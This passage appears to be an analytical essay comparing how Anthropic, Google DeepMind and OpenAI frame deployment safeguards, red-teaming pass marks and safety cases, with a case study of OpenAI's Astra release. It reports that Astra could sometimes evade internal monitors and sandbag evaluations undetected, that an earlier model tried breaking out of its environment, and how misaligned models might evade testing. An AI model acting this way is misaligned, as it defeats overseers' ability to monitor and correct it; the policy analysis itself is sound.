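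Anthropic could have assessed its monitoring first, chosen a pass mark based on what it found, and written the mark down before bringing in the testers. The criterion did not require that order, so Anthropic could look at the red-team results before deciding what level of success by the testers would have been too high. In the changelog, it nevertheless assured readers that for general access systems "we still require passing intensive red-teaming", although outsiders could not tell what passing meant without a stated mark.

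Anthropic also repeated, almost word for word, its 2023 warning about released weights and unmoderated fine-tuning. It kept all seven criteria and the footnote unchanged in its May 2025 revision (version 2.2).

### From the report to the decision

Version 1.0 had not named anyone to decide whether the experts' findings amounted to a pass. Version 2.0 set out a procedure. Anthropic's staff would first write a Safeguards Report, which described the safeguards, made "an affirmative case" that they satisfied the criteria and recommended what to do about deployment. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made "the ultimate determination". If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. The board and the Trust received the decision but did not have to approve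 it. (In version 2.0, Anthropic listed the wrong document at this step, the Capability Report on the model's abilities. The text of version 2.2 has the Safeguards Report.)

Anthropic would ask internal teams and outside experts for feedback, generally to improve its future methods. For "high-stakes issues", Anthropic wrote, the two officials would "likely" seek feedback before deciding. Staff with regular clearance would see summaries of the reports, a smaller group would see nearly complete versions, and the public would get summaries when the model came out. The two officials, or their successors, would have to approve the safeguards again at least once a year.

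Anthropic also promised to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic's staff had written the report, sent it to the right people and told the board, and would not need to judge whether the report's argument was any good.

Anthropic still promised to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not make the required case. The burden of proof lay with the company, so an inconclusive Safeguards Report counted as a failure, whereas a promise to act once someone has demonstrated a danger would not require action in that case.

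The restrictions came in steps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve interim measures that were faster or simpler but gave "the same level of assurance". Examples included blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for a dangerous subject and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If those were not enough, Anthropic would replace the model with one below the threshold, though it expected this to be rarely necessary.

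In another footnote, Anthropic explained that meeting the ASL-3 security standard was enough for it to continue training, even if its deployment safeguards were inadequate. If its weights were secure but anyone could jailbreak its product, Anthropic would have had to keep the product off the market but could have continued training a more capable model.

Anthropic also said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to act. In version 1.0, Anthropic had imagined loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent,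 and only in consultation with governments.

In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic set out a similar case for a different danger. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would draw on evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment and the safeguards around it. Human testers can imitate a person trying to extract a recipe, but it is much harder to run a test that would show a model has no hidden goals, and Anthropic did not name one.

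### The dispute over version 2.0

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, argued that the new policy was weaker and vaguer than the old one. It mainly objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with descriptions of what it hoped to achieve, so outsiders could no longer check the company and had to trust it instead.

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman described the deployment safeguards as "more meta — more like we'll make a safety case". He thought this was acceptable because it is hard to specify the exact safeguards, and how to verify them, years ahead. But he said it made the decision procedure extremely important, and that this procedure was little more than "CEO and RSO decide". He also judged that the policy failed what he called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing catastrophic risk. A policy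 passes this test if it would still be sufficient in the hands of a company that did not share Anthropic's concerns.

When readers asked about SaferAI's criticism, Stein-Perlman agreed that the policy as a whole was vaguer and that the deployment standard was weaker, though the changes to that standard did not "feel huge" to him. He thought the threshold for AI research was much weaker, but not the security standard. He also doubted that the old policy had been as precise as SaferAI suggested. The two red-teaming texts support his view, since the new one is mostly looser and the old one already left much to Anthropic's judgment.

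Another commenter replied that version 2.0 was "much more specific (less vague) on what needs to be defended against". Anthropic had replaced the phrase "non-state actors" with a list of groups that its safeguards did and did not have to stop, and had said more about how it would map threats and validate its defenses. The reply persuaded Stein-Perlman, who added a note that committing a company to specific measures would waste resources when nobody knows which will work best. He still thought a strong version of the approach needed outside auditors.

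The commenter's point was about the security standard, and it is less convincing for deployment. The security standard lists attackers, from activist hackers to corporate spies. For deployment, Anthropic referred only to "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" and left itself to decide who they were. It became more specific about the work it had to do, such as mapping threats and showing that it could respond to jailbreaks, but less specific about what its testers had to find.

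The participants then discussed whether anyone could audit such a case. One, writing on Anthropic's behalf, knew of no outside organization able to do it and called such an audit "a fabricated option". Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic could give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, better access before a release and let it publish its findings. A member of METR wrote that the nonprofit did have limited staff, but that companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger constraint. The member added that METR could review an evaluation plan or place an employee inside a company to watch its process, and that either would take much less work than a full evaluation.

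### How Google DeepMind dropped its target

Google DeepMind's first test came closer to requiring a particular result. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, introduced capability thresholds, which it called "Critical Capability Levels", and four levels of deployment safeguard. Level 0 was the existing practice. At Level 1, the company would apply the industry's usual protections against a particular dangerous ability and red-team them from time to time. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could reach the ability at all, which Google DeepMind called an open research problem.

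At Level 2, Google DeepMind would use a safety case to set a robustness target meant to keep incidents below a number chosen beforehand. It would deploy the model only after demonstrating that the safeguards met the target. Suppose the company would tolerate no more than two serious incidents a year and expected 400 serious attempts. The safeguards would then have to stop at least 99.5 percent of the attempts, and a red team would test whether they did.

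In the 2024 text, Google DeepMind described what Level 2 required but never tied it to a particular threshold, so readers could not tell when the company would have to meet it. It called the levels "illustrative" and put off deciding which dangerous abilities needed which level. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique of that version, found "basically no details" in the deployment levels.

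Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) replaced the four levels with a single process. Staff would develop safeguards and a safety case together, testing the safeguards and assessing the likelihood and consequences of misuse. The company would make the model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" found the safety case adequate for every critical level the model had reached. Staff would update the case after release as red-teaming continued and their understanding of the threats changed.

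Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that it had derived the process from Level 2. It considered the process worth applying to all critical levels, including those that would have called for Level 3. Google DeepMind (2025) accurately described the change as "a more consistent procedure" for applying deployment safeguards, since every critical level now required a safety case and a review. But the company dropped the robustness target and the rule that testing must show the safeguards had met it. It no longer promised a target, though a governance body could still insist on one.

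Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, widened the review to cover all external deployments of a model at a critical level, where the previous version had covered only general availability. It also extended the review to large-scale use inside the company for models that could greatly speed up AI research. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described the reviews as detailed analyses showing how it had reduced risks to "manageable levels".

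The company also explained for the first time what would make a safety case adequate. The evidence had to suggest that safeguards had reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level". Staff could consider factors such as the model's refusal rate, its resistance to jailbreaks, the size of the release and how often people had tried to misuse similar models. For misuse, they could also consider other companies' models. If a rival had already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, Google DeepMind's model would be "less likely to materially increase risk". Google DeepMind acknowledged that its assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

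Google DeepMind made residual risk the main subject of the review in version 3.1, released in April 2026. The governance function must now find this risk acceptable, and if a model has reached a critical level, staff add a safety case to the risk assessment. The company also introduced lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but not severe harm, which require a residual risk assessment but no safety case.

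| Version | What must be true before deployment | Deployments covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 (Level 2) | Safeguards have demonstrably met a robustness target | Not specified |
| 2.0, February 2025 | A governance body finds the safety case adequate | General availability |
| 3.0, September 2025 | A governance function finds the safety case adequate, with added risk at an acceptable level | All external, plus large-scale internal use for AI research abilities |
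| 3.1, April 2026 | A governance function finds residual risk acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels | External, plus high-risk internal use for AI research and misalignment |

The versions would treat the same test result differently. Suppose Google DeepMind aims to stop 99 percent of attacks on a model that could help with biological weapons, and its red team succeeds in 3 percent of its attacks. Under Level 2 of the 2024 text, the company could not deploy the model until it had improved the safeguards or justified a new target. Under version 2.0, the governance body could accept the 3 percent if the safety case explained why misuse remained unlikely. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, the company could also base its case on the release being small or on a rival's model being poorly protected.

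The later texts are stricter in other respects. Version 2.0 did not require a review for a model that Google DeepMind shared with only a few business customers, but version 3.0 did. Version 3.1 also covers less extreme dangers, but makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. For these releases, the company may skip the full assessment of the model's abilities if the governance function decides that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

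Google DeepMind's version 3.1 names no official or committee as the governance function. Its new section on governance refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews and to procedures for escalating decisions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the lower thresholds and stronger security but calls this section "thin" and concludes that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Anthropic's version 2.0, by contrast, identified the two people who would have to defend the decision.

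## Tests that ask whether risk is sufficiently minimized

OpenAI adopted a test based on the level of remaining risk in April 2025, a year before Google DeepMind made residual risk the main subject of its reviews. A developer passes this kind of test if its decision-makers conclude that the remaining risk is low enough, regardless of which safeguards reduced it. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may deploy a model that reaches the High threshold only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards must also do this during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

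### A phrase without a definition

OpenAI uses "sufficiently minimize" throughout the document and never defines it. For a model that could help novices make biological weapons, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards "meeting High standard". An appendix gives that standard, which is that safeguards should sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm from misuse. OpenAI also leaves undefined other terms that might have set a limit. For example, monitoring should stop attackers before they cause an "unacceptable scale of harm", but OpenAI does not say what scale that is.

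People could apply the phrase in at least two ways, by judging how much the safeguards reduce risk or how much risk remains. Suppose OpenAI's staff estimate that a model without safeguards would add a 10 percent chance per year of an attack that kills thousands, and that safeguards would cut this to 1 percent. Someone using the first reading might be satisfied with the 90 percent reduction, while someone using the second would probably reject a 1 percent chance of such an attack every year. The second reading fits the text better because OpenAI wants its staff to assess residual risk, but they would still have to decide how much to tolerate.

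OpenAI also applies the rule unevenly across the three areas it tracks. For hacking at the High threshold, it requires safeguards against misuse before an external release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For biology and chemistry, it requires only the misuse safeguards. For AI self-improvement, its table of thresholds lists only security controls, although the general rule covers every High model. The table therefore includes no deployment safeguards for a model that has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant.

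OpenAI gave even less guidance for the Critical threshold. All its examples of safeguards are for models at the High threshold, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

### The claims behind the judgment

OpenAI sets out how its staff should prepare to judge whether risk is sufficiently minimized. They identify the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each, decide how to measure whether each safeguard works, and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. For a classifier, the threshold might be catching 98 percent of the weapons questions in a test set.

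These efficacy thresholds are the closest version 2 comes to requiring a result. But OpenAI's staff choose the numbers, the company does not promise to publish them, and a safeguard that misses its threshold does not automatically stop a release.

To argue that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, OpenAI can make three kinds of claim. The table gives some of its examples.

| Claim | Example safeguards | Example measures of efficacy |
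|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help | Training the model to refuse; removing dangerous knowledge from its training data | How often red-teamers succeed with given resources; results of jailbreak bounties; jailbreaks found in past products |
| Usage monitoring: the company stops attackers in time | Automated blocking; human review; bans; reports to the police | Share of harmful requests detected; time taken to patch a new jailbreak; red-teamers' success at opening accounts unnoticed |
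| Trust-based access: the people with access will not cause the harm | Identity checks; limits on use; release to small groups first | Gradual release with close monitoring for abuse |

OpenAI needs only "one or more" of these claims for each route to harm. A company could therefore give a model with no refusals to thirty vaccine laboratories, as long as it had good grounds to trust everyone with access. In the Norland case, where one chemist in twenty extracted a workable method after nearly fifty hours, the company could stop claiming robustness and rely on monitoring. It would then have to show that it would have suspended an ordinary customer's account long before the fiftieth hour.

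This flexibility is sensible, since a vetted laboratory and an anonymous customer pose different risks. Anthropic's version 2.0 also allowed for this difference, but required the company to meet all seven criteria. Under OpenAI's rule, one strong claim can be enough, but so can a weak claim that the decision-makers overrate.

None of the safeguards in the table is mandatory. OpenAI calls them illustrative and warns readers not to treat them as "a definitive checklist". OpenAI is firmer on security, where it lists practices it "will require". The measures of efficacy are also optional, and some are much better than others. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman doubted that the number of jailbreaks in past products could show much about the risk from a sophisticated team that repeatedly jailbreaks a new one. He thought this measure made sense only for harms that would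 require many such teams, so that OpenAI could tolerate a few of them succeeding.

One or more claims are also enough for misaligned models. OpenAI can argue that a model can't act on its own for long enough to cause severe harm, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could use to do damage.

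Stein-Perlman was most worried about the claims on values and instructions, because OpenAI proposed to support them largely by watching how models behave. A model that wanted to cause harm might act so rarely that testing would miss it. If it acted once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. The chance of catching it would be even lower if the model could recognize a test. He thought the claims about oversight and restricted access could be good, though he expected flaws in how OpenAI would assess them. In one of OpenAI's examples, red-teamers train a model to be hostile, then check whether the monitors catch it. This avoids his main objection, because the result does not depend on whether the released model behaved honestly when its developers tested it.

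### From the report to the decision

OpenAI starts with a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. If the Safety Advisory Group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, the company also needs a Safeguards Report. This report should match each route to harm with the safeguards against it, detail how well they work, assess the residual risk and note any important gaps in the information. OpenAI says it based the two reports on Anthropic's 2024 policy.

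The advisory group can recommend a release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient. An inconclusive report should therefore lead to more testing or stronger safeguards, much as an unconvincing case counted as a failure under Anthropic's version 2.0. OpenAI also wants the group's demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk.

The group's confidence is not binding, however. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say in the group's decisions. As under the trial framework, leadership can act without the group, and the board can reverse a decision, but a release does not need the board's prior approval.

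Stein-Perlman advised readers to assume that OpenAI would do whatever its leadership wanted, and he did not expect the advisory group or the board to object successfully. That prediction about people cannot be checked against the text, but it accurately reflects the advisory group's formal lack of a veto.

OpenAI will review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. It sets no deadline for the review and does not promise to withdraw the model in the meantime. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy had suggested a deadline for fixing dangerous jailbreaks.

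### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It first has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this.

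Suppose a competitor sells a model that can plan attacks on power grids, and its safeguards stop 40 percent of harmful requests. OpenAI has an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 99 percent. Attackers can already use the competitor's model, so OpenAI might argue that weakening its own safeguards would make little difference. The last condition would let OpenAI weaken them until they stopped only 41 percent of harmful requests. The condition on overall risk might rule this out, for example if OpenAI had many more users or its model was more reliable, but OpenAI would make that assessment itself.

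If every developer followed the same clause, they could not take turns undercutting one another, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it was responding to. They could still all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. Anthropic's similar clause in version 2.0 included a promise to press the US government to act, whereas OpenAI's main protection against a race to the bottom is its promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

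Stein-Perlman approved of the clause, though he did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. He valued the promise to say so publicly and share supporting information. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, if they ever were.

OpenAI also considers rival models in its ordinary test, where these conditions do not apply. When the advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI instructs it to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The group could therefore conclude that a release adds little to the existing danger and find its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI would not have lowered any stated requirement, so it would have no duty to announce an adjustment. The clause warns the public only of changes that OpenAI treats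 as adjustments.

### What replaced the second score

In version 2, OpenAI dropped the trial framework's upper limit on a model's score after mitigation. It also described its old method of rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model as "flawed".

The criticism was justified, because a model that answers few dangerous questions with its safeguards on may only be refusing plain requests. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about growing a virus with its safeguards off, and 2 with them on. With a good jailbreak, it might answer 58 despite the safeguards. Stein-Perlman called the old approach "totally inadequate" for this reason, and he considered robustness and the other new claims about misuse valid ways to show that safeguards work.

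OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, explaining that they had played no part in how it carried out the framework. As a result, the framework no longer had a stated level that a model had to stay below once its safeguards were on. OpenAI could have kept this ceiling and fixed the measurement, for example by requiring that a model score no higher than medium under attack by skilled jailbreakers.

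OpenAI also weakened its rules on outside checks. In 2023 it promised independent audits, but now it will arrange outside testing of safeguards if it decides a release warrants it and if good testers are available. Stein-Perlman called the new wording "weaker but more honest" because he thought OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

The new test also covered fewer dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject for research. If a model could help with a radiological weapon, OpenAI would consult the US government and strengthen its safeguards, but it did not set a threshold at which the "sufficiently minimize" rule would apply. But the framework now had separate safeguards for misalignment, which, as Stein-Perlman noted, had received a single sentence in the trial version.

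### Are the requirements stronger?

When it announced version 2, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" risks in practice. The requirements are stronger for the work leading up to a decision, since staff have to trace the routes to harm, measure each safeguard and write down the residual risk. None of this was part of the old score, which a company could have obtained by running the same evaluation twice. The rule on large-scale internal use is also a substantive addition, because a model that can hack its developer's systems is dangerous before any customer can use it.

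But the text does not support OpenAI's claim about what the phrase means. Staff who followed every step would produce a thorough report, but they could not tell from the framework whether the risk it described was low enough.

Stein-Perlman similarly objected that the sections on safeguards mostly do not mention a "level of assurance", meaning how sure the company has to be that its safeguards work. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He also observed that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right rule for any dangerous ability at any level. Because the rule is always correct, it cannot help anyone decide a difficult case.

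The text supports his objection, with two small qualifications. The advisory group has to be "confident" before it recommends a release, which sets a vague level of assurance that leadership can override. The efficacy thresholds also commit OpenAI to choosing a level for each safeguard, even if nobody outside the company ever sees it. If OpenAI published those thresholds before testing, much of the objection would no longer apply.

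### The first Critical model

OpenAI first applied the test to a Critical model in 2026. It warned about Astra on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company then planned to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, and to pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

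Version 2 called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified what would meet a Critical standard. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI came closest to doing so by stating two aims. Safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. These aims are more specific than "sufficiently minimize" because they identify what the safeguards have to stop, but they set no limit on how often the safeguards may fail. By then, OpenAI had continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on August 28 it had restarted the large training run it had put on hold.

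In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It was still conducting a new wave of red-teaming at the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a public summary of the Safeguards Report. According to the company, the full report informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. This is the process set out in version 2. OpenAI's staff considered three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system costing billions of dollars.

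The safeguards match the claims in the framework fairly closely. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, and made it refuse more for accounts that looked risky. Classifiers check conversations for dangerous content, and a specially trained model decides whether to block an answer. A separate system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. Only vetted users can get the most advanced hacking help. The table gives the main test results.

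| What was under test | Result for Astra | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of hacking jailbreaks, model alone | 91.5% | 59% |
| Refusal of requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, with safeguards on | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Acceptance of harmless biology requests, with safeguards on | 95.3% | 99% |
| Attempts to break into surrounding systems when stuck on a hacking task, without production safeguards | None | 56% of tests |
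| Jailbreaks meeting the severity criteria, found by four outside firms | None | Not given |

### What the results could support

The improvement in refusals is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. OpenAI had built the jailbreak prompts to defeat its earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. To reduce this problem for Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker facing only refusals would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. OpenAI's case therefore depends on the classifiers and other layers.

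Tests of the whole system are more relevant to the decision. OpenAI tested previously reported hacking jailbreaks, and none produced an exploit that counted as a success on its benchmark. New searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added measures against them. One part of the automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. The attackers could often see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' rules, which ordinary users cannot see.

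The four outside firms also had more access than a customer would, including feedback on which layer had blocked them. They found no severe jailbreak, which is the result closest to Anthropic's original requirement that experts "fail to elicit" dangerous help. But OpenAI's in-house attackers had succeeded, so under Anthropic's 2023 wording OpenAI would have had to fix the weaknesses and show that thorough testing no longer found anything significant. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any such model, and instead aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort".

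In biology, where Astra is at High, the system did not refuse 17.1 percent of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal. Astra would probably have failed if xAI's 2025 limit of 1 in 20 had applied to these questions, although an answer that is not a refusal may still be harmless. OpenAI said it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because a novice would need repeated, tailored help to make a weapon. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". This argument is reasonable for novices, but it would not cover a trained microbiologist who needed one missing step.

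For vetted users, the decision depends much more on trust. On a set of tasks that involved writing a sample exploit to prove a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4 percent with standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access program for people who defend computer systems. Defenders need this help to work out which flaws to fix first. An attacker who took over a defender's account would find it just as useful, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security. Access is still limited even for these users, with Astra fully completing only 3.5 percent of a separate, wider set of hacking requests.

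The evidence on misalignment is the most mixed. Astra never took the opportunity to misbehave in the test that OpenAI had based on the Hugging Face break-in, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and when researchers told it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. It could also do badly on purpose in an evaluation without being detected.

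OpenAI uses monitoring of this kind as a second layer of protection behind the model's training. It warned that the external monitor may miss misaligned behavior or may intervene only after the model has done harm. For one type of connection that businesses use, it can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

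OpenAI published a good deal of evidence, and most of it suggests that Astra's safeguards are stronger than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement is not enough by itself, because Astra is also much more dangerous. OpenAI's summary of the Safeguards Report did not disclose the efficacy thresholds that version 2 tells its staff to set, or an estimate of the residual risk. Readers can see the safeguards' scores but have to take the company's word that they were high enough. OpenAI was more open about dangerous abilities. For a virology test, it gave both a threshold of 31 percent, based on the scores of human experts, and Astra's score of 55.78 percent.

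### The unfinished revision

OpenAI had already announced in August that it would revise version 2 of its framework, writing that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond" the current one. Some of its new working rules were also much more exact. If training monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An outside auditor with the logs could check whether they had done so.

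On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

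*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how reviews under the guidelines would work. Another member of staff looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI should also have a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

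These vetoes resemble the ones Mowshowitz wanted in 2023 and would give the reviewers a power that the Safety Advisory Group lacks. But the guidelines are for training, so they would not have changed the decision to release Astra. 卜 also reported that OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines internally.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains its models in environments without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has got online. The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The figure alone does not show whether this is fast enough, which would depend on how much damage a model could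 do in that time.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a version 3 of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the laws of California and the European Union, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation". OpenAI's next Critical model would therefore be subject to both the April 2025 test and the new rules on training.

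## Adequacy as a finding in the company's own risk report

Before releasing a dangerous model, OpenAI's leaders must conclude that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Anthropic dropped its promise of a formal finding before each release when it adopted *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on February 24, 2026. It now assesses its safeguards in a Risk Report, which covers many models at once and comes out every three to six months. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

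### One standard becomes two

Anthropic's 2024 deployment standard described what adequate safeguards would achieve and required the company to show that it had them before releasing a model. In version 3.0, Anthropic turned the description into a recommendation for the whole industry and set out its own plans in a separate column of the same table.

The first recommendation concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. (Version 2.0 had also included nuclear and radiological weapons.) The developer of such a model should make a "strong argument" that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this will probably require limits on the model's behavior or quick detection of misuse,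 along with a strong case that jailbreakers cannot reliably get around these measures for long.

In the column for its own commitments, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It expects to meet the recommendation continuously but says it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting.

| | Version 2.0 standard | Industry recommendation since 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan since 3.0 |
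|---|---|---|---|
| What should be true | The system is robust to persistent misuse, under seven criteria | A strong argument shows that small groups are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | ASL-3 protections are as good as before or better |
| Anthropic's commitment | A condition of deployment | An expectation, without a guarantee | A promise, with specifics that may change |
| If Anthropic falls short | It restricts deployment | It discusses the gap in a Risk Report | It reports the change, usually in a Risk Report |

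A "strong argument" is not obviously a lower standard than the "compelling case" that Anthropic required of itself in 2024. The two differ more in who has to meet the standard and who judges the result. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Until such a system exists, Anthropic's executives judge the company's arguments.

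The Norland case has yet another outcome under this policy. One of Norland's twenty chemists extracted a workable method for a nerve agent after nearly fifty hours. Norland would now ask whether small groups had become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it could reasonably answer no, because few attackers have a chemist's training and a week to spend on jailbreaking. If it answered yes, it would have to discuss the problem in its next Risk Report, but the failed argument would not by itself stop the release.

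### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

In the policy, Anthropic described a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while less careful ones carried on, those others would set the pace of development and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

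Anthropic gave more practical reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. It had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade governments and other companies. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

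Governments had meanwhile moved slowly, and Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later thresholds alone. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argues in an appendix that fixed lists of controls for future models are too rigid.

These reasons are more persuasive for future thresholds than for the one Anthropic had already reached. In the same announcement, the company wrote that the ASL-3 standard was feasible and that it had put the safeguards in place on its own at reasonable cost. It could have kept the 2024 deployment condition for models at that threshold and loosened it only for later thresholds. Anthropic does not explain why it also changed a standard it could meet into an expectation.

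### As robust as the first classifiers

Anthropic kept one comparative requirement for its deployment safeguards. The ASL-3 protections it will maintain include "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Anthropic deployed these classifiers with its other ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The policy does not date the "initial" version, but it links the protections to that month's announcement.

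Unlike "strong argument," the requirement has a fixed reference point. If Anthropic replaced its classifiers with a weaker set, someone with access to both could run the same attacks on each and show that the company had violated the requirement. Anthropic has much of what it would need for such a test. In October, it reported that it had run an automated red-teaming system against three generations of its production classifiers, using the same eight questions from its bug bounties. The system did at least as well as the best human submission in all 24 combinations of classifier and question. Anthropic did not say how the three generations compared with one another.

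"Robust" could also refer to how well classifiers perform against the same set of attacks or to the share of attacks in current use that they stop. In an invented example, the first classifiers stop 95 percent of the jailbreaks in use in 2025. By 2027, attackers have better methods, which would get past the old classifiers 60 percent of the time and the new ones 20 percent. The new classifiers are much better against the same attacks, but they stop only 80 percent of the attacks in use, so users can extract dangerous help more easily than they could in 2025.

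In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of safety goals that accompanies the policy, Anthropic (2026) favors the comparison on equal attacks. It promises to maintain the rigor of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. Version 2.0 required robustness to persistent misuse, which Anthropic will now "hope and expect" to achieve. The comparison also leaves out the capabilities of the model behind the classifiers. If a newer model can provide far more information about pathogens, a leak that was tolerable in 2025 could become much more dangerous even with the same classifiers.

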